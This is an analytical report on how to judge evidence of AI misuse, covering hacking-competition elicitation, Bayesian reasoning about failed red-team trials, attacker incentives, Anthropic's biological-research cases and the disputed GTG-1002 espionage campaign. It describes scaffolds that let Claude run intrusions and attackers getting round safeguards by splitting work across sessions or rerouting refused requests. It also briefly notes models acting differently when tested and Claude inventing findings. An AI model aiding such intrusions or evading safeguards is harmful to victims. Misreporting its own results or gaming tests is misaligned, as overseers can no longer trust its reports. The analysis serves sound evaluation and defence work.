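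The first competition had 20 puzzles and lasted 48 hours, with $7,500 in prize money. All the puzzles could be solved on the competitor's own computer, to make entry easy for AI teams. Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half of them. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI agent finished 20th out of 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 5 per cent of all teams and the top 13 per cent of those that solved anything.

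Palisade had therefore underestimated its own agent as well as everyone else's. The gap between 14 and 19 is only a rough measure of what outsiders added, because the agents may have used different models. More work did not always produce a better result. The top team spent about 500 hours developing its agent, while another team solved 19 puzzles after 17 hours, much of it spent on prompts that stopped the model from guessing and made it inspect the task first. Palisade also entered Claude Code with little more than a suitable prompt, and it solved 19 too.

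The second competition was harder, with 62 puzzles and more than 8,000 human teams, and the agent's design made a large difference. The agent with 500 hours of work behind it solved 20 puzzles and finished 859th, roughly in the top tenth. Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5. Its software was not designed to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the puzzles required. If Palisade had run only that agent, the results would have suggested that AI could solve just 5 of the puzzles.

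Even these results fell short of the most that AI could do. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI for authorized hacking. None accepted, though one they had not invited took part. Only two AI teams entered the second competition.

These scores are now out of date. Petrov and Volkov estimated that agents could solve half of the puzzles that took a typical competitor about an hour. According to AISI, by May 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100 per cent on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking problems, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. Puzzles can't reveal much of an elicitation gap in models that already solve nearly all of them, so testers now have to look for the gap in longer tasks such as cyber ranges.

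### How much effort is enough

Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that testers should find out what a model could do if it were enhanced about as much as a motivated bad actor would enhance it. Otherwise, a developer may release a model with weak safeguards and learn only later, when somebody discovers a new technique, that it was more dangerous than the tests showed.

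The standard is sensible but hard to apply. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because there is always another way to improve a model's performance. Google DeepMind considers having testers put in more effort than any attacker would, but thinks this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. It leaves open how much effort is right.

Deciding which bad actor to match is part of the difficulty. A small-time fraudster may spend an evening on a prompt, while an intelligence service can assign a team to it for a year. A released model also attracts many attackers, and if one of them finds a good technique, others can copy it. The relevant comparison may then be the best result any of them gets, which can be far above the rest. In Palisade's second competition, the top agent solved 20 puzzles and the other three solved 5 or fewer. A tester's access to a version without safeguards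 makes up for some of this, but nobody has measured how much attacker effort it offsets.

AISI is working on a way to define a minimum computing budget for an informative test. It wants to check whether the hardest task that a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows. Testers would then have a reason to stop adding tokens, but they still would not know when to stop improving the scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that an apparent plateau may come from a limit on time or steps, or from poor handling of a long task.

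Most developers say little about how they choose their methods for eliciting a model's capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the policy justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 per cent for acknowledging that elicitation should match what attackers could do and naming some methods, but they gave no figures. Five developers scored zero.

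The policies were weaker on what happens after the test. Seven of the 12 developers scored 10 per cent or less on explaining how later improvements, such as a better scaffold or more fine-tuning, would affect their assessments. Microsoft was an exception, promising to retest its models at least every six months to account for such improvements. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the policies contained, so a developer may do more or less in practice than its score suggests. But outsiders who read that a model failed a dangerous-capability test will often have no stated reason to believe the developer tried as hard as an attacker would.

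### What a failed test proves

*Safety Cases* (2024) observes that it is easier to show that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. Failed attempts to elicit a capability are still some evidence that the model lacks it, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much they prove.

Suppose that a testing procedure succeeds with probability q₁ on a model that has the capability and with probability q₀ on one that lacks it. (Kaur writes of models with elevated and acceptable risk, but the calculation is the same.) If the trials are independent, a capable model fails all n of them with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ, and an incapable one with probability (1 − q₀)ⁿ. Dividing the second probability by the first shows how many times likelier the failures are if the capability is absent. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio expresses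 the evidence in bits:

$$\text{evidence against the capability} = n \log_2 \frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

Each bit halves the odds that the model has the capability. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and the last column assumes even odds before the test.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed trials | Bits | Odds after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.17 | 9 to 1 against the capability |
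| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | about 7.6 to 1 against |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 5 | 0 | still even |

All three procedures succeed nine times out of ten on a capable model, but one failure of the first is stronger evidence that a model is incapable than five failures of the second. When q₀ is 0.85, an incapable model would pass almost as often as a capable one, so a failed trial does little to distinguish them.

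A model can pass a test without having the capability being tested. The judge that mistook Claude's refusals for harmful answers would have passed a model that gave no harmful help, and a scaffold with enough built-in expertise could let a weak model complete a task. Both raise q₀, so a high success rate does not by itself show that a test is good at distinguishing models that have the capability from those that lack it.

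Poor elicitation instead lowers q₁. Results so far suggest that a model given only 20 million tokens on The Last Ones will fail, even if it could finish the attack with a larger budget. In that case q₁ is close to zero, and a hundred failures would be almost no evidence that the model is incapable of the attack.

To learn q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. They run the same procedure on it and count the successes. Without this, they can't tell whether a new model failed because it lacked the ability or because the procedure would have failed with any model. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none report the success rate.

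The Last Ones is a useful example because some models have completed it. With 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Suppose another model fails ten times under the same conditions, and a model without the ability would never succeed, so q₀ is zero. If we set q₁ to GPT-5.5's success rate of 0.3, the ten failures provide about 5.1 bits of evidence against the ability and cut the odds that the model has it by a factor of 35. Using Mythos Preview's rate of 0.6 instead raises the evidence to about 13.2 bits and the factor to roughly 9,500.

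Both answers count strongly against the capability, but they differ enormously, and the choice between them depends on ten runs of each control. The result also applies only to the procedure used. A scaffold that works well with Mythos Preview may work poorly with the new model. If so, the true q₁ for the new model is lower, and its failures are weaker evidence against the capability. For a capability that no model has yet shown, testers may have no natural control.

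The calculation also requires independent trials, and testers can easily count too many. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the outcome of each prompt depends on the ones before it. An independent trial starts over with a different person or a new random seed and carries nothing over. Likewise, five runs that fail because of the same broken tool do not count as five failures. If a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, a rate measured on the control may be too high for that model, and its failures are then weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

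Skilled elicitation can be far more informative than a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with a safer one that does so for one in 2,000. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against the first model (q₁) and a 10% chance against the second (q₀). If it fails, that is as much evidence that the model is the safer one as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful answer. So for rare and serious harms, improving the elicitation procedure is usually a better use of effort than adding prompts.

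### Misuse of last year's models, and tests of them

Attackers can push a model hard only if they have access to it. Anthropic found that the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse it found of its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. Yet a version of Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests in spring 2026. On this evidence, the tests covered stronger models than the known attacks did.

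Limited access explains some of the difference. As Riegler and colleagues recount, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 with restricted access and no plans for general release. In June, a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for all customers until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. Anthropic also credits its safeguards, which it says greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have tried these models and given up, or found that cheaper ones were good enough.

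Some misuse may also have escaped notice. Without an estimate of how often Anthropic's monitoring would catch misuse of these models, we can't say how strongly the absence of recorded cases counts as evidence that none occurred. It is still reasonable to suspect that recorded misuse lags behind what the newest models can do. If so, a break-in carried out with an older Opus model shows the least that people can do with that model, and the minimum for the newest models may be much higher. This lag will matter more once attackers can get similarly capable models elsewhere, or once a restricted model becomes widely available.

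Published tests can be out of date too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

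Many papers don't give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Their sample also consists mostly of ordinary applied research, not tests for dangerous capabilities. But it shows that the testers with a head start are developers and institutes with early access. An academic finding that "AI" cannot do something may describe a model weaker than the ones criminals were using when the paper came out.

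## What attackers want, and what their choices leave unseen

Access and effort limit what attackers could do with a model, but what they do also depends on what they want. A tester wants to find the model's limit and can make the task harder until the model fails. A thief wants money for little work, and a spy wants to read somebody's mail for as long as possible without the owner noticing. Thieves and spies can stop pushing the model once it gets them what they want, which may be well short of its limit.

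Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the security firm's investigations in 2025, reports that criminal groups sought immediate impact and tried to stop victims from recovering, while espionage groups tried to stay inside networks for as long as they could. Anthropic's cases show a similar difference. In one breach, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft in hours, and one operator carelessly exposed the address of a server used in the operation. The Russian group GTG-20006, by contrast, tried to keep people from noticing that it had hijacked their messaging accounts. A cyber range that doesn't penalize noisy attacks, such as The Last Ones, therefore simulates criminal theft better than espionage.

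### Why attackers may leave a method unused

If nobody has found attackers using AI for a particular kind of break-in, we can't tell why from the record alone. The model may be unable to do it. Attackers may also have an easier method that works, the new one may cost more than it earns, or fear of arrest or the model's safeguards may put them off.

A small calculation shows how much the attacker's goal matters. If an attack costs c, succeeds with probability p and is worth V to the attacker when it succeeds, the expected profit is

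$$pV - c$$

The figures below are invented. In this example, a successful break-in earns a thief $10,000 on average, and one ministry's mail is worth $1 million to a spy.

| Method | Cost per target | Chance of success | Thief's expected profit | Spy's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | $50 | 1% | $50 | $9,950 |
| New method | $3,000 | 20% | −$1,000 | $197,000 |
| New method, cheaper model | $500 | 20% | $1,500 | $199,500 |

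At $3,000, the new method isn't worth using for the thief, although it succeeds 20 times as often. If a cheaper model cut the cost to $500, the thief would have good reason to switch, and security firms would see a wave of new attacks that used a capability that had existed all along. The spy would pay either price but would also try hardest to keep the method hidden. The formula leaves out deterrence, and subtracting the expected cost of arrest could make even the $500 version not worth using.

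### Old methods, used faster

Security firms mostly describe AI helping attackers do familiar things faster. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) looked at the malware and other tools that attackers had developed with AI's help. In the median case, 55 known examples of malware already performed the same function. Less than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that AI's main impact is "currently operational", along with a warning that this conclusion may become obsolete as AI advances. The report covers breaches up to October 2025 and has no data on Mythos.

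Rapid7 (2026) also found that attackers in 2025 relied on proven methods and chose flaws they considered reliable. In 43.9 per cent of the incidents it responded to, the attacker got in through a valid account without multi-factor authentication, the second check that many services require at login. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes attackers as in the early stages of adopting AI and most breaches as following familiar paths. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, attackers treat AI as infrastructure they buy and fit into their existing work, and weigh its efficiency against its reliability and cost.

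Attackers already preferred old methods before they had useful AI. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites evidence that exploit kits, the ready-made packages behind millions of attacks, had settled at three or four exploits each, and that attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. *Security* (2018) found that attackers exploited one common type of website flaw much less often than the steady stream of new discoveries would suggest. If attackers favour old methods whether or not AI can supply new ones, their continued use of old methods is weak evidence of a limit on AI.

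The old methods also still work, so few thieves would pay to develop new ones. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on their systems that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Of the listed flaws with detectable activity, attackers exploited nearly half on almost every day of the year, and 80 per cent of those had been on the public register since before 2024.

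Some attackers may keep new methods secret. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes a typical pattern in which a skilled hacker keeps a new exploit private while vulnerable websites are plentiful, then sells or publishes it when those sites run out. If attackers do the same with flaws that an AI model finds, investigators may not see those flaws until long afterwards.

The economics of online crime also discourage invention. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied early use of AI in the cybercrime underground, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They describe a trade with no research budget, no outside investors and no way to protect a new idea from rivals, where most people use other people's scripts. Less skilled criminals found AI coding tools of little use compared with those scripts. AI mainly changed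 work that was already highly automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that models' safeguards were limiting new harms, so deterrence probably explains some of the gaps in the record of misuse.

Like Lukošiūtė and Swanda, they warn that a technique can work in a laboratory without improving any criminal's business. That matters for forecasts of crime, but it isn't a reason to lower estimates of what the models can do. Their study also concentrates on the underground and leaves out spies and serious organised crime groups, who have more money and better reasons to pay for a new method.

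Counting the flaws that AI helped to find leaves the same question open. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent. The ratio for all flaws was 1.4 per cent, so attackers ignored nearly all published flaws, whether or not AI had helped to find them. The count cannot include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves. It also misses most of what defenders have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive work, had produced more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had led to published entries in the public register, and attackers had exploited one of those.

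When most attackers don't use a model for a task, we can sometimes rule out the model's inability as the reason, because one attacker did use it that way. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users sought help with developing malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) used a model to move between machines inside a network. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, was one of the 54. It built a scaffold that let Claude do this with little direction, so at least one model of that period could do it with a suitable scaffold. The other users may have lacked such a scaffold, met refusals or had no need to go further.

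Attackers' choices may also be changing. The share of users whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, partly because more of them sought help with live operations. Better detection may account for some of the rise. The 832 accounts are a subset, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. Anthropic also gave some of the results to Verizon, so the two reports are not independent.

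Economic incentives can explain most of attackers' preference for old methods, but they don't show that models could have done more. Attacks on well-defended targets would be more informative. If spies with plenty of money and a strong model repeatedly failed where known methods also fail, the model's limited ability would become a more likely explanation.

### What real motives add

Motive can also make misuse better evidence than a test, because attackers will do things that a safety institute would not, such as fire a rocket to see whether a model's code works. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours went back to Claude to find out why. It hid its purpose and divided the work among sessions. Safeguards blocked many of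 its requests, but some got through. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, so the case is better evidence of the group's persistence than of what the model could achieve.

Misusers can also break rules that testers must follow. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a breach of a software provider to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. A Chinese company that ran fake dating apps had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company also used other firms' models for pictures and suggested replies, and hired real people for video calls. No ethics board would approve an experiment that deceived that many people, and a test of Claude alone would not have measured what it could do in combination with the other models and the hired staff.

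Volunteers in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worked set hours for eight weeks, but an attacker who expects a large payment or fears an enemy can keep trying for much longer. A method that fails in a short trial may therefore still work for someone who badly wants the result.

### When silence is evidence

A harm may be within a model's reach and still never appear in a published report. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups have access to a capable model, 1 per cent of them attempt a certain harm in a year, and 30 per cent of those attempts succeed. Investigators detect 40 per cent of the successes and publish half of what they detect. All of these numbers are invented. The expected number of reports in a year, λ, is

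$$\lambda = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.6$$

There would be ten attempts and three successes on average, but fewer than one report. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda} = e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

So even with three successful attacks a year, the public record would be empty slightly more often than not. Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

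| Assumptions | Expected reports a year | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.6 | 55% |
| 3% of attempts succeed, not 30% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.1% of actors try, not 1% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 90% detected and 90% published | 2.43 | 9% |
| 10,000 actors, not 1,000 | 6 | 0.2% |

Suppose we think attempts are equally likely to have a success rate of 3 per cent or 30 per cent. A year without reports has a 94 per cent chance under the lower rate and a 55 per cent chance under the higher, so it moves the odds to only about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Five years without reports would move them to about 15 to 1. With 10,000 actors, one such year would move them to more than 200 to 1. As a rough guide, a lack of reports becomes informative when we would have expected about three, because the chance of seeing none is then 5 per cent.

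Even a long period without reports does not show whether the model rarely succeeds or people rarely try, because both can produce the same expected number of reports, as in two of the rows. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of how many people try. AI developers can make one because their monitoring can catch an attempt before it succeeds. If they detected 40 per cent of the ten attempts and published half of those, we would expect two reports a year and see none only about 14 per cent of the time.

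Real reports cluster more than the formula allows for. Anthropic published five biological cases in one document, and such batches make empty years more common than a Poisson distribution with the same average would predict. Detection may also depend on the attacker's skill. If the best attackers succeed most often and leave the fewest traces, the published cases will overrepresent clumsy attackers.

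The share of people who try may also change. The security expert Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that doctors rarely poison people and virus researchers rarely make weapons because the long training that gave them their skills also taught them a code of ethics. AI can give the ability to people who never had the training. Schneier offers no data on how much protection the training provided, but if he is right, we can infer little from the rarity of past attacks about a future in which many more people have the ability.

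### Scientists with unclear motives

Anthropic's five biological cases involve people who did have the training. All five concern research that could be used for medicine or weapons. In each case, the user reached Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it, or through a service that hid the user's identity.

| Subject | Who used Claude | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers on a reseller's platform, with work planned at a military institute | Nothing on the blocked grant application; later, editing of research documents |
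| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, all from weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Help with a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones |
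| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Help with computer-based redesign and with progress reports |

Anthropic describes these people as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It found the work worrying because of the content, the institutions involved and the users' efforts to conceal themselves. The toxin researcher, for example, asked Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that nobody can determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and armed forces also fund research to protect their own troops. The users may have hidden their identities because they worked for a secret programme, or because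 they wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where it isn't offered.

Anthropic's report argues that obvious malice is usually a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a careful one would make the work look harmless. It adds that scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. This example weakens Schneier's argument, because professional ethics offer little protection when scientists don't know that they are working on a weapon. If a weapons researcher and a vaccine researcher would send Claude much the same requests, we can't tell from the requests which one sent them. Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

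The cases also provide little evidence of how much Claude helped. Anthropic judges that the uplift in the bird flu case was limited, mostly routine help with data analysis and study design. It supports this by pointing out that the models involved cannot do expert-level biology, but it would have learned that largely from tests, so its judgment is not an independent check on those tests. In the orthopoxvirus case, a much stronger model wrote the whole application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, but Anthropic does not say how good the draft was or whether the project won funding.

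Unlike the unskilled criminal who gets little out of a model, these users could judge Claude's answers, and some appeared to have laboratories and samples. Their uplift might be small as a ratio, because they could do so much without AI, but what they could achieve with the model might be far beyond a novice's reach. Saving such a team a modest amount of time could matter more than greatly improving a beginner's success rate.

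Safeguards only partly stopped the work, though the title of WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, might suggest otherwise. They blocked the chikungunya application and confined the bird flu researcher to weaker models, but the venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of a ban, and had arranged to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. As Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered.

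In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company did not say how many of the others caused concern. Nobody has established that any of the five published cases was an attempt to cause harm, so we can't use them to estimate how often people try to make biological weapons with AI.

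## Who can check the evidence

Nearly everything the public knows about those five biological cases comes from Anthropic, because only the company and its users saw the conversations. A sceptical reader of any threat report would check whether the event happened, whether anyone used AI in it, how much of the work the AI did, and who was responsible. Good evidence on one of these questions may not settle the others.

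In May 2026, somebody flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, with malicious packages. RubyGems removed more than 500 of them and suspended new registrations for four days, so the event is not in doubt. Researchers linked the event to OpenAI agents. According to the AI Incident Database's *information security* page, OpenAI confirmed use of the platform but had not verified that its agents uploaded the packages, and RubyGems could not confirm that an AI had written them.

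An attacker can also use AI in a crime that succeeds for other reasons. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an automatically written summary, describes a hacker who had the Chinese model DeepSeek run attacks by itself. Those attacks failed at the targets' login checks, but the hacker's manual attacks succeeded in stealing data. Recording the case as a successful AI break-in would wrongly attribute the success of the manual attacks to the AI.

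### GTG-1002, as Anthropic described it

The dispute over the GTG-1002 espionage campaign involved all four points. Anthropic published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in November 2025. The company said that in mid-September it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

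A human operator began each attack by entering a target into a framework the group had built. The framework divided the work into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, which ran ordinary open-source security tools. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided whether to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

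Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the pattern and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person typing. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, claiming to have credentials that did not work and reporting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

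Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, repeated the account under oath in December 2025. In his testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He also said that most of the intrusion attempts failed and that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. A witness under oath risks more by lying, but being under oath doesn't make a preliminary estimate more accurate.

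### What the critics disputed

Most of the early criticism concerned what the report left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. A specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology publication The Stack, complained that readers could not learn which tools the attackers used, what they took or who was at risk. BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* that it had asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

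This objection mainly concerns whether the event happened. With indicators, a company could search its own records for signs of the attack. Investigators could also compare the indicators with traces left by known groups, which would help establish who was responsible. The indicators would be much less useful for showing that the attackers used AI. A victim's records may show the commands an intruder ran, but usually not whether a person, a script or a language model wrote them.

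In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Some specialists could therefore check the attack against their own records, but everyone else had to trust them or Anthropic.

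Beaumont also objected that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic's report likewise describes the tools as overwhelmingly open-source, so the disagreement is about how much the AI added. If a standard scanner found a weakness, Claude's contribution was to choose the scanner, run it and interpret the output. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done anyway. She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene.

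The figure of 80 to 90 per cent doesn't settle this, because Anthropic never says exactly what it is a percentage of. The report refers to tactical operations, tactical work and total effort, and Graham referred to campaign tasks. The report gives times for two parts of an attack. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes; in the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is about 1 to 14 per cent, while Anthropic puts it at 10 to 20 per cent for the campaign. Either the human share of the time was larger in the rest of the campaign, or Anthropic was counting something other than hours.

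None of these figures clearly includes the work of building the framework, which Klein described as the hardest part and as done by humans. In an invented example, Claude does work that would have taken people 900 hours and the operators work for 100, so Claude's share is 90 per cent. If the framework took another 1,000 hours to build, Claude's share of the whole project is 45 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is the better guide to the effort of attacking one more target, and the 45 per cent figure to the effort of becoming able to do so.

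A percentage is easier to check when it is based on a count of something definite. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* reports that Claude Code generated and executed about three-quarters of the commands that controlled the compromised computers in a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. Anyone with the logs could recount the commands, although a trivial command counts as much as the one that opened the network.

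Some critics called the report "made up", which would mean that the attackers had not used Claude as described. Beaumont and Easterly made narrower objections. Only Anthropic and the attackers have direct records of the conversations, so outsiders could test whether Claude was used this way only if one of them released the logs. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework with a public version of ChatGPT earlier in 2025 and had automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Their experiment makes the account more plausible because it suggests that such a campaign was feasible at the time, but it does not show that this one took place.

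Critics also complained that the report did not explain why Anthropic blamed China. Klein later gave some of the reasons but said he could not disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its choice of targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, since a private company in the same time zone would keep them too, and someone trying to mislead investigators could imitate them. The overlaps in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but outsiders haven't seen them.

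Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that a Chinese state group with access to private models would choose a closely monitored American one, unless it wanted people to notice. But the group may simply have found that Claude worked better. Anthropic was more cautious in its September 2026 report, which referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". However, the report also used "suspected" for other groups and did not say that Anthropic had changed its mind.

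Many later accounts of GTG-1002 add no evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on Anthropic's report for the facts in its letter inviting the company to testify. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classed the campaign as an incident based on press articles. The AI Incident Database lists stories from the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and many other outlets about the same disclosure. The security firm Check Point retold the story in July 2026. A reader who treated these publishers as independent sources would greatly overestimate how well the campaign had been confirmed.

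Retelling also introduced errors. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described approximately 30 US targets, although Graham had described them as foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic's report does not name the victims. A victim could confirm the event by coming forward, and so could a company that received the indicators and found matching traces.

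### Evidence from outside the AI company

A report by the security firm Volexity, published a month before Anthropic's, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Volexity gave indicators for a series of attacks by a group believed to have links to China, so others could check that the attacks had happened. But it had no access to the group's conversations with a model. According to The Stack, Volexity inferred the use of language models from the pace and variety of the campaigns and from decisions that made no sense. It was highly confident in this but warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

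Attackers sometimes leave their own files exposed, which can give outside researchers evidence to examine. Researchers at Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of 1,395 files from a four-day campaign in July 2026 against a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI...* reports that the operators built their system from freely available agent software and ran up to eight agents at once. The system mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

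These files are better evidence of how the AI worked than a victim could provide, because they record how it ranked possible routes and switched between them. Dream could not tell which model the agents used. It also declined to name the victim, which the *Financial Times*, citing an unnamed source, identified as Taiwan. Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group or country, but it took the operators' use of Simplified Chinese with each other as a sign of a probable connection to China. Files that attackers leave behind may also be incomplete or planted.

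Victims can confirm that they were breached and what they lost. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reported a finding by the security firm NorForge that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI*, a Greek article based on Reuters, adds that the affected companies included Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, which said they had dealt with or contained the incidents. Their statements support NorForge's account of the event but don't show that AI agents did nearly all the work, because the companies were in no position to see that.

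Microsoft and Anthropic both investigated one of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Microsoft had already published its findings on the campaign, which redirected hotel guests' internet traffic, and linked it to part of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic then described how GTG-20006 had used Claude in its operations, including this one. Microsoft's findings are separate evidence of the attack itself, but the two attributions may not be independent, because Anthropic cited Microsoft's investigation and called its own conclusion "consistent with public reporting".

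Government statements need the same care. An alert about a specific attack can be the best evidence of who was responsible if it rests on intelligence that no company has. But the House committee's letter about GTG-1002 had no separate source. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand forecast that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months, but its warning did not confirm any particular case.

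| Source | Did it happen? | Did anyone use AI? | How much did AI do? | Who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer's logs | Often, from commands and stolen data in the conversations | Yes | Good evidence, except for work done elsewhere | Account details and connections |
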